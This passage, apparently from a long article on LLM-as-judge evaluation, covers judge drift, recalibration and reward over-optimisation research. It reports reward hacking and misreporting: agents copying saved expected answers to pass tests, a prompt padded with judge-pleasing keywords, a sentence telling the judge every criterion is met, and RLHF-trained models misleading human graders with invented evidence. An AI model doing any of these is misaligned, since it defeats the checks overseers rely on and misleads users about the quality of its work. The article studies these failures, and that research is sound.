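- The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which also picks examples, using a model of which sets are likely to score well.

By default, recalibration followed a fixed schedule, after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. To create drift, the researchers abruptly changed the distribution of human scores after item 214 but kept the judge model and human standard the same. The table gives the GPT judge's median results on three Low-First streams. The percentages show how much lower the error was than with the untuned starting prompt.

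| Items | Medium rubric method: error | Compared with untuned prompt | GEPA then TPE: error | Compared with untuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the shift | 0.37 | 58.0% better | 0.41 | 50.6% better |
| 215–265, just after it | 0.66 | 12.1% worse | 0.49 | 20.5% better |
| 266–417, after one recalibration | 0.69 | 10.8% better | 0.51 | 25.9% better |
| 418–500, after another | 0.52 | 24.9% better | 0.51 | 27.0% better |

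The rubric method had the larger lead before the shift and lost all of it afterwards. But the percentages overstate the change, because the untuned prompt's error changed too. Calculated from the table, that error was roughly 0.85 before the shift, 0.6 just after it and 0.7 at the end. The GEPA-then-TPE judge's own error rose slightly on later turns, so its apparent recovery from 20.5% to 27.0% came entirely from the untuned prompt getting worse. The rubric judge's error did eventually fall, but it stayed above its level before the shift.

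The untuned prompt was also probably easy to beat. It covered only bias, and its instructions were to score each response relative to others, even though the prompt had room for only one response.

The first recalibration after the shift may have helped the rubric judge so little because of how the program chose its data. By default, the program wrote new rubrics from the turns since the last recalibration and tested them on turns from the interval before that. At item 265, it tested the candidates on turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. It couldn't test rubrics on later turns until item 417. On another type of stream, the same method was 77.7% worse than the untuned prompt just after the shift and 106.4% worse after the next recalibration, but ended 35.8% better. The medium version also chose among 13 rubrics using only 16 turns, so luck probably raised the winning rubric's score.

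Other combinations were steadier. With the Gemma judge on the Low-First streams, the larger version of TPE had an error between 0.53 and 0.57 in all four intervals. It improved less than the rubric methods before the shift but barely worsened after it. The best method also differed between the two judge models, so a method that worked for one judge may not suit its replacement.

Kleinkop and colleagues say the rubric method's fall is consistent with specialising to past feedback, but doesn't prove that overfitting caused it. The turns after the shift came from a different distribution, which could also explain the fall. Testing the judge on unused turns like those before the shift would help separate the two explanations. The program also received a human score immediately after every turn, whereas a deployed judge would get fewer, later and less reliable scores. The results come from one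 dataset, with three runs for each type of stream.

### A different model behind the same name

A judge can change even if the team leaves its prompt alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that providers can fine-tune or compress a model, or change the hidden instructions it receives. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the probabilities that hosted models assigned to their output. During 2025, it detected changes to models whose names stayed the same, including GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service and xAI's Grok 4. Such changes don't necessarily affect a judge's verdicts. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same, and probably only the way the model split text into tokens had changed.

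Most evidence about the effect on grades comes from comparing versions with different names, which indicates what could happen if a provider moved a team from one version to another. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, made five such comparisons using essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The average score changed in all five, by up to 133 points. A school that changed judges between two classes could mistake a shift of that size for a decline in its students' writing. Agreement with human scores changed in four of the five, so tracking it would often have revealed that something had changed. Some of the model names were aliases that a provider can point to a new version, and one model became unavailable during the study.

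*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found larger changes in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each model rated the papers from 1 to 4 on the official review form, where 3 or 4 favours acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers at 3 or 4, while Opus 5.5 rated 10% that high. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison.

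The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly. On another 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between repeated runs of the same version. They differed mainly in how good a paper had to be for them to accept it. Even after both were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% of a smaller set of papers and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%. When Guo instead counted each version's top 30% as accepted, the two made the same decision on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with their original ratings, but their agreement with human reviewers didn't clearly improve.

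A new version isn't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of open-weight models on machine-learning research proposals. They describe the score that version v gives to item x as

s_v(x) = g_v( w_v · z(x) + b_v )

where z(x) holds the judge's assessments on each criterion, w_v the weights it puts on them, b_v a constant that makes it harsher or more lenient, and g_v the conversion to the scoring scale. A new version can change any of these, and each change needs a different response.

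If only b_v changes, all the scores move together and the team can correct them with a score mapping. Qwen 3.6 came closest to this, scoring proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did. If w_v changes, some items swap places in the ranking, and no mapping from old scores to new ones can restore the order, so the team has to rescore the items or keep the old judge. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher, so its average score hardly changed.

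If g_v flattens, the scores no longer separate good work from bad, and the team shouldn't use the new version for that task. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each. Its top 30% of proposals differed from its predecessor's by 59%. But repeated runs of the same version already produced different top 30% sets, and changing versions added only 14 points to that turnover, compared with 35 points for Gemma.

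Switching to another provider's judge can be just as disruptive. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five judges from three providers assess 4,000 chatbot comparisons that people had voted on. Each judge's ranking of the nine chatbots correlated with the human ranking, but the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

### Agreement on one kind of work may not transfer to another

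A team may also start using its judge for a different task, assuming it will agree with people as well as it did before. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this by comparing judges on four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 model in the study was 46.3% accurate and the largest was 67.8% accurate. On PandaLM, a broader set, the small model scored 77.9% and the large one 76.9%. No judge was best on all four datasets.

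The same model can fail on one task and work on another. Mistral Small 3.2's scores collapsed on research proposals, but Zhang and Yang found that it could still tell good from bad on 48 code-review items. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rubric edits can preserve agreement on a benchmark while changing the judge's verdicts in another domain. The support company needs human grades of sales conversations if it wants its judge to grade them.

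### Finding the cause

The team can't tell from a fall in agreement which of the four causes is responsible. To narrow it down, they can run the current judge on the old conversations again and have the support lead regrade those conversations without seeing the earlier grades.

| Cause | Judge's grades on old conversations | Support lead's grades on old conversations |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of cases | Stay about the same | Stay about the same |
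| Changed policy | Stay about the same | Change where the new rule applies |
| Changed judge model | Change | Stay about the same |
| Revised agent | Stay about the same | Stay about the same |

To tell whether new cases or the revised agent caused the disagreement, the team can run the old agent on recent requests and have the lead grade its replies. If the judge agrees with her on the old agent's replies but not on the new agent's, the revision is probably the cause.

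Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, automated the check for a changed judge with a system in which the current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of human-graded items, called anchors. A change in the agent can't affect these items, so a lasting change in the gap between judge and human scores points to the judge. Partway through a stream of chatbot answers, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five items, the system detected the change in all 60 runs, but the median delay was 498 items. On summaries, it detected the same change in 50 of 60 runs. Because the anchors' human grades stay fixed, the system can't detect a new policy unless someone regrades them.

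### When to recalibrate

A fixed schedule is simple, but a judge may grade badly for weeks before the next recalibration. The alternative is to recalibrate when recent errors exceed a limit. Kleinkop and colleagues tested this with the GPT judge on the Low-First streams. Their program averaged the error over the last 20 or 50 turns and recalibrated if the average reached 0.4 or 0.6. It then waited for a full set of new turns before recalibrating again.

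| Rule for recalibrating | GEPA: error over the whole stream | Medium rubric method: error over the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Last 20 turns, limit of 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Last 20 turns, limit of 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Last 50 turns, limit of 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Last 50 turns, limit of 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The most responsive rule did best with both methods. GEPA's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Kleinkop and colleagues elsewhere give its error on the fixed schedule as 0.55. The most responsive rule also recalibrated most often, so its better results could be due to good timing, extra tuning or both. Its limit of 0.4 was below the average error that either method achieved, so it probably often triggered as soon as it had 20 new scores. In that case it worked much like a fixed schedule with shorter intervals.

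Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Li tested a common approach that compares a rolling average with its starting level after every new observation, at the usual 5% significance level each time. It raised an alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed. Each check adds another chance of a misleading result by luck, as does each version of a judge that a team tries.

Li's system avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake W of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by an amount that depends on how far the judge's gap from the human score differs from its starting average. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets don't make money on average, and

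P( W ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α

so the team can check as often as it likes. The full system raises the bar further because it tests several criteria in both directions. It gave false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams.

A false alarm matters because each unnecessary recalibration risks fitting the judge to random variation in the grades, especially when the team uses only the newest ones. Suppose the support lead grades 20 random conversations a week and 5% of conversations are refund disputes. There is a 36% chance that a week's grades include no disputes, so a new judge prompt could score best that week even if it no longer included the rule about refunds. Using ten weeks of grades almost removes this problem, but for weeks after a policy change most of those grades would follow the old policy. Recalibrating more often helps the judge keep up with change but also fits it more closely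 to recent cases. The distribution in Kleinkop and colleagues' streams shifted only once, so we don't know how well their most frequently recalibrated judges would have handled the earlier kinds of cases if these had returned.

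## What happens when the agent is optimised against the calibrated judge?

If the team kept a revision of the agent because the judge scored it well, the judge's mistakes may have contributed to that score. When customers start asking about new things, by contrast, that change has nothing to do with the judge's mistakes.

Suppose the support company's agent falsely tells a customer that a refund is on its way in one conversation in 1,000, and the judge gives these replies its highest score. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 95% chance of containing none of them. Even if people graded every conversation, these replies would lower the judge's agreement with them by only 0.1 percentage points. The team then tries several new sets of instructions for the agent. One tells it to reassure customers, and with those instructions the agent makes false refund promises in a fifth of conversations.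 That version may well get the highest pass rate, but the judge is now wrong about at least a fifth of its conversations.

The team measured agreement on conversations that nobody had selected for their judge scores, so the figure is weak evidence of agreement on conversations from an agent chosen for high scores. Judge errors in a consistent direction matter most here. Wahi reports that a judge of code quality gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained live login credentials and silently discarded every error. The judge called the error handling defensive. An agent optimised against this judge could raise its score by discarding more errors.

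### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind this effect, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

**The regressional form** arises whenever the judge's score is an imperfect measure of quality. Picking the reply with the highest score favours replies that are good and also replies on which the judge's error happened to be positive. Let X be a reply's true quality, with average μ, and let the judge's score be X + Z, where Z is an independent error that averages zero. If both are normally distributed, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a reply with judge score s as

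E[X | X + Z = s] = μ + (s − μ) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The same correction applies to the best of several judge versions, where only part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose replies have an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. Judge scores then correlate with true quality at 0.71, which many teams would be happy with, but a reply that scores 80 has an expected quality of only 65.

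In the next table, the agent writes several replies to each request and the team keeps the one with the highest judge score. In the last column, one reply in 1,000 has a true quality of 30, but an added flaw in the judge gives it a higher score than any normal reply.

| Replies per request | Judge's score for the chosen reply, random errors only | True quality, random errors only | True quality, with the added flaw |
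|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 61 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 46 |

If the judge makes only random errors, its score exaggerates the improvement, but true quality keeps rising. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart effect to beat, because a team can correct for it with Bayes' rule, as the formula above does. If the judge also has the flaw, true quality rises at first and then falls below its starting level, because among 1,000 replies there is a 63% chance that at least one exploits it.

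The reassuring result in the third column therefore depends on the judge having no rare, very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general version of this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of differences between measure and goal, and long tails make the strong version more likely.

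**The extremal form** occurs when optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range in which the judge's score tracked quality. In the support lead's 50 conversations, replies might run from 40 to 200 words, and the longer ones might usually be better because they explain the next step. A judge that learned to reward detail would grade these replies accurately, but it might also give high scores to a revised agent's 900-word replies, which customers won't read. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour can change sharply, with little warning.

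**The causal form** involves a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the result as a proxy that someone can change without affecting the goal. For example, replies that cite a policy number may usually be correct because the agent looked up the policy first. If the team tells the agent to cite a policy number in every reply, the agent may add numbers without looking anything up. The judge's scores would then rise, but the answers would be no more accurate.

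**The adversarial form** requires an agent that games the measure. A support agent might add a sentence telling the judge that the conversation meets every criterion. Wahi saw a more direct version in early tests of contract analysis. Agents with file access found saved results containing the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases, whereas the same agent passed 68.1% without those files or any tools. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the exact string it had found.

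### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Over-optimisation means raising a proxy score past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured where that point lies. Their judges were reward models, which are language models trained on pairs of responses to give a higher score to the one people would prefer.

Human grades at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a text-writing model against each proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold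 model.

The researchers tried two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights step by step so that it writes high-scoring responses more often.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

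KL = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model writes response y, π(y) is the probability that the optimised model writes it, and the average runs over the optimised model's responses. The KL is 0 if these probabilities are unchanged. Suppose the optimised model writes only the kinds of responses that the original wrote one time in 100, and keeps their relative proportions. The KL is then log 100, about 4.6. For best-of-n, the KL is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, the formula Gao and colleagues used.

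With d as the square root of the KL, they fitted these curves to the gold score, measured as the gain over the original model:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on properties of the proxy, such as its size and how much data it was trained on. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), though Gao and colleagues doubt that its formula holds near d = 0, where the slope is infinite.

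As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values. The best-of-n curve then gives these gains:

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Selecting from 16 responses already gives 90% of the maximum gain. Selection does little damage until it becomes extreme, and the gain would not return to zero until the number of responses reached about 24 million.

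Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A text-writing model five times larger gained less from optimisation and reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers thought this might depend on their training settings.

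The researchers attributed the α term partly to the regressional form and most of the β term to the extremal one. If regressional errors of the kind in the formula above were the only problem, gold scores would have kept rising with proxy scores, but they didn't. The researchers didn't think their models were capable enough to produce the adversarial form, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

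Agreement on ordinary outputs had some value in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on the validation pairs held up about equally well at n = 1,000, whatever their size and amount of training data. A judge that agrees better with people should therefore tolerate more optimisation, but the team can't work out from its agreement score where the peak is.

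The "human" standard in all these results was a gold model trained on human labels, which may not match the labellers' real intentions. A proxy could therefore score perfectly against the gold model and still miss what people want. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that their experiments don't capture this source of over-optimisation. They add that real errors might behave differently from the ones they measured, because reward models resemble one another.

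### What later work confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall has appeared repeatedly since. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimising against a fixed reward model usually follows this course, with the learned score almost always improving but true performance improving only at first. It adds that larger reward models aren't always feasible, because developers usually build them from language models that have already had extensive and costly pretraining.

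*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods that train a model directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The standard was again a model, with GPT-4 judging which responses were better. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

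Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the average gain over the original model can't exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

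More data helps very slowly under this rule. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by about 37%. Doubling the KL that the data can support requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a √log M curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and a log M curve explained 99.0%, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The two curves fit too similarly to choose between them from this comparison alone, but with the larger proxies and noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √log M.

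Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a team wouldn't have. They didn't test the rule on human preferences or on a model whose weights change during training. The numbers also don't apply to a judge like the support company's, which is a general language model that starts with a lot of knowledge about customer service. The company uses its 50 human grades only to adjust the judge's prompt, so it can't work out how many grades it needs from a threshold such as 2,000 comparisons for training a reward model. The pattern of true quality rising and then falling is more likely to apply.

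### Does recalibrating on the new agent's outputs help?

If optimisation leads the agent to produce kinds of output on which nobody has checked the judge, the natural response is to collect human grades for those outputs and recalibrate. Language model developers do this through iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs from the current model, and developers train a new reward model on the comparisons, then use it to optimise the language model again.

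Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their curve. If optimisation covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy each time, the final gold score should be

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single round, this adds βd log k, which would be about 1.39βd for four rounds. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together across rounds. Fresh labels don't reduce the losses in the α term, such as those from regressional Goodhart.

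Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a text-writing model with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer. They trained a proxy of 70 or 160 million parameters on these choices, then optimised the text-writing model against it for 6,000 steps. They tested the results on 2,000 unseen instructions and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

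Iteration helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, versions that restarted from the original text-writing model kept positive gold scores even at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained in every configuration.

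The results depended on what the researchers carried over between rounds:

- **Preference data.** Training each new proxy on all the comparisons so far worked best. Using only the newest 1,000 still beat the first round by a wide margin, so the improvement didn't come only from having more data. Comparisons of the current model's outputs were useful in themselves.
- **The text-writing model.** Restarting from the original model in every round was the most robust choice. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised. Blending the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but couldn't rescue the worst runs.
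- **Old reward models.** Averaging the proxies from different rounds did no better than using the newest one when the proxies were small. With the larger proxies, combining them came close to the best method by the fourth round.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the gold model labelled every comparison consistently at almost no cost. A support lead who grades new conversations after every revision gives fewer and less consistent labels. Wolf and colleagues also changed the model's weights, whereas the support company rewrites instructions.

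By analogy, the company should have its lead grade conversations from each new agent and add them to the old ones. If an agent has learned to exploit the judge, going back to earlier instructions may work better than patching the current ones. Nobody has yet tested this advice on a loop that changes only prompts.

### An agent that learned the judge's vocabulary

In Wahi's contract-review loop, the agent's prompt adapted to the judge. The agent had to explain each clause it flagged, and the judge checked whether the explanation meant the same as the human reviewer's.

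The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that the agent began every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects didn't change. According to Wahi, nothing in the edit history had pointed to the judge's sensitivity to keywords, but the search still found it. Testing the new prompt on fresh contracts with the same judge probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the preamble would have raised the judge's scores there too.

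Some of the rise may come from correct explanations that the judge had previously failed. Wahi reports elsewhere that the judge rejected an agent's sound explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so the original 23.1% may have been too low. But the agent hadn't become better at finding problems in contracts, and a team looking only at the pass rate would have thought it had.

Wahi doesn't say how many cases the two percentages are based on. The compliance suites had fewer than 20 cases each, and in a set that small, 23.1% can only be 3 of 13, while 80.0% requires a set of 5, 10 or 15. The percentages must therefore cover different numbers of cases, or pool several suites. Like Wahi's other results, the two rates come from single runs on internal systems, so they don't show how often a search finds such a weakness.

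### A judge that passed its tests and shortened the essays

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used a judge's preferences to train a small, 0.6-billion-parameter Chinese language model to write short essays that sounded less like AI. The prompts asked for essays of about 300 characters.

Before using the judge, Qian tested it on 16 pairs of texts with known right answers. It got all 16 right, though with so few pairs its true accuracy could be as low as about 81%. The judge then compared 382 pairs of essays by the small model. It compared each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Qian kept the 307 pairs on which both verdicts agreed and set aside 240 of them for training.

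Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other. Qian also used the judge to measure success, counting a tie with the untrained model as half a win.

| Training | Median length in characters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 237 | – |
| DPO on 89 pairs | 151 | Win rate 83.3% |
| DPO on 240 pairs | 75 | Rejected as too short |
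| DPO on 90 pairs of nearly equal length | 121 | Rejected as too short |
| DPO on 240 pairs, strong anchor | 173 | Rejected because the style gains disappeared |
| DPO on 240 pairs, weak anchor | 156 | Win rate 77.1% |

After training on 240 pairs, the essays shrank to a quarter of the requested length. Qian traces this to the judge, which had preferred the shorter text in 68% of the agreed pairs. This bias would hardly be noticeable on a single pair, but training turned it into a general rule that shorter is better. Using pairs of nearly equal length didn't solve the problem, because the conversational style the judge favoured also tends to be brief.

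The repair added an anchor to the training objective. With y⁺ as the preferred text, x as the prompt and |y⁺| as the text's length, the model minimised

L = L_DPO − w × (1/|y⁺|) × log p(y⁺ | x)

The extra term rewards the model for making the preferred texts likely, not just more likely than the rejected ones, which keeps its essays closer to the preferred texts in length. A weight w of 0.3 restored more of the length but lost the improvement in style. With w at 0.1, the model kept that improvement and still beat the untrained model in the judge's comparisons.

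It is unclear how well the repair worked on length, because Qian's text gives the median after the repair as 213 characters and the results table gives 156. The table's figure is about half the length the prompts asked for and almost the same as the median after the first round of training.

Qian rejected the 75-character model on a length check set in advance and didn't have the judge score it, so we don't know whether the judge would have preferred the collapsed essays. The experiment does show that a judge's mild leaning can have a drastic effect when the judge supplies the training signal. The longer run also used more training steps, so the extra pairs may not be the only cause of the collapse.

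The judge had passed a weaker test than the support company's judge. Known-answer pairs check whether a judge can recognise a clear difference, but not whether people would agree with its choice between two similar essays. Qian says the judge's match with human preferences remains unconfirmed because the human evaluations were too small. The 83.3% and 77.1% show only that training improved results as measured by the same judge that had chosen the training data.

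In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) advise against diagnosing a form of Goodhart effect from symptoms alone, because each form needs evidence of its mechanism. The symptoms may suggest that Qian's case is extremal and Wahi's causal, but they don't establish it. The shorter essays in Qian's pairs may have been better because, for instance, they repeated themselves less, and the link between brevity and quality may have no longer held only at extreme lengths. Or brevity may never have affected quality and merely accompanied a better style. Human grades of essays at several lengths, with the style held constant, would help to separate these explanations.

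### Light selection and heavy training

The risk depends on how strongly the team optimises. If the agent writes four replies and the team sends the one with the highest judge score, the agent itself doesn't change. A kind of reply that it writes with probability p appears among the four with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁴ ≤ 4p

so selection can at most quadruple how often customers see it. The false refund promises that occurred once in 1,000 conversations would occur at most four times in 1,000. At this level, the likelier disappointment is the one Landesberg measured, where the judge couldn't reliably tell which of four answers was best.

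Training against the judge has no such limit. It can make a rare kind of output typical, as it did with Qian's short essays. Repeated selection can do the same if each round's winners become training data for the next. If the judge always ranked one kind of reply first and the agent learned to reproduce the winners exactly, five rounds of best-of-four could raise that kind of reply from 0.1% of conversations to about 64%.

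Rewriting the agent's instructions can change its behaviour as much as a heavier intervention can. In Wahi's case, one change to the prompt put the preamble on every explanation. The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent's behaviour has changed, and even KL divergence has limits. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, and noted that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. A team that has made only one or two edits still needs fresh human grades if the agent's replies now look different.

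## Can the agent learn to please human graders without doing better work?

Fresh human grades can expose an agent that exploits the judge, but only if the graders can see what the judge missed. When the support agent falsely tells a customer that a refund is on its way, a support lead who checks the order record will fail the conversation. If she reads only the conversation, she can't tell that the confirmation is false, so she passes it. A judge tuned on her grades will probably pass it too.

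Suppose the company tells its agent to end every conversation by confirming that the problem is solved, and the agent does so even when it hasn't solved anything. The table compares 100 conversations from each version, with the lead grading from the text alone:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled correctly | 80 | 75 |
| Requests mishandled, and the lead notices | 16 | 5 |
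| Requests mishandled, and the lead doesn't notice | 4 | 20 |
| Lead's pass rate | 84% | 95% |
| Judge's agreement with the lead | 95% | 95% |

The pass rate rises by 11 points while the agent gets worse, and the level of agreement between the judge and the lead doesn't show the decline. The lead can't see these failures from the text alone, so grading another thousand conversations the same way, or adding a colleague who also reads only the text, wouldn't reveal them.

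### A direct test with time-limited graders

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback can teach a model to please real human graders without doing better work. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could compare the answers people approved with the correct ones.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the dataset, 34 on average. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using three different rewards:

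- For question answering, one reward model had learned from human verdicts on arguments of this kind.
- Another had learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts.
- For programming, a model earned the reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because graders in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

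They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The graders assessed outputs for 250 questions per dataset from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced each one. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Graders' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
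|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. For the Chatbot Arena reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) restates the result as a fall of 1.8 points. The last column shows what Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, which is the share of incorrect outputs that graders judged correct. They calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed. After training with the task-specific reward, graders judged more than half of these incorrect outputs correct.

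The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a grader wrote. The graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier. Training on true correctness instead improved correctness, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

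The programming reward also shows that agreement with human graders is a poor defence here. The reward's correlation with the graders' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between graders, while true correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. A team choosing an automatic grader by its agreement with people would have preferred the two simple tests to the full set.

### What a reanalysis changed

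Chandna, Fluri and Carroll critique this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. The model being trained therefore often couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't identify it, so the model could learn little except how to argue persuasively.

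The critics reran the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave both models the full story, and had the trained model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, though their appendix gives the rise as from 36% to 70%. This time, the reward and true correctness improved together.

They also ran a version that kept the other changes but again hid the story from the reward model and cut it short for the model being trained. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story mattered. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose as accuracy fell, didn't return. This run therefore doesn't support Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the missing text alone caused the pattern. The change of model or the added reasoning may also have helped remove it.

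*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say truncation is common in popular training software and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended deception, but they stand by their claim to have shown it.

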